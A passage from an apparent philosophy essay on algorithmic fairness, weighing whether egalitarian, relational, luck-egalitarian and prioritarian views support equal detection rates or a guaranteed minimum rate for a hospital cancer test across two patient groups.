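| 1 | 50%, 16% | 2 | 84% |
| −1 | 50%, 84% | −2 | 16% |

When Y is the disadvantaged group, a larger reward for complying raises compliance in both groups until the rates match. If Y is the advantaged group, only a penalty for complying equalises the rates, and it lowers compliance in both groups. Both outcomes satisfy the demand for equal rates, so somebody has to check whether compliance will rise or fall.

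### Whether the egalitarian argument still supports the rule

The argument for group fairness assumed that egalitarians seek to equalise outcomes between racial and gender groups. A hospital that only guarantees a minimum rate does not need this assumption. It can justify the guarantee by saying that anyone with cancer is entitled to a reasonably good test, which would be true even if there were only one group.

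The two justifications support different complaints. A patient in A may object that the test misses too many cancers, or that it works less well for her than for people in B. Only the second complaint compares her with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers on algorithmic fairness discuss both kinds, whether or not the non-comparative ones are properly about fairness. If the minimum is 75%, a patient in A has no complaint under the sufficiency rule, but if the gap exists because developers neglected her group, an egalitarian would still object to the neglect.

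Relational egalitarians can accept a minimum without giving up their principle, since Anderson already wants one for the goods that people need to live as equals. The minimum then depends on what equality of standing requires, and may have to be higher if a poor test would confirm a belief that the lives of people in A matter less. Maximin resembles Rawls's difference principle, though Rawls applied his to the basic institutions of a whole society.

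Luck egalitarians can support a minimum rate as a compromise because it prevents some undeserved harm. But suppose the test finds 85% of cancers in A and 90% in B. If A's patients have worse chances through no choice of their own, the gap is still unjust on the luck egalitarian view. Luck egalitarians can tolerate it because closing it now would cause more deaths in B, and still ask the hospital to spend its next research budget on A.

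Someone who simply gives priority to the worse off is no longer an egalitarian, because she cares how badly people fare, not how they compare with others. She may still help the same groups an egalitarian would, because race and gender often indicate who is badly off. But she would have to stop favouring a group once its members were no longer worse off in absolute terms than the other people she could help.
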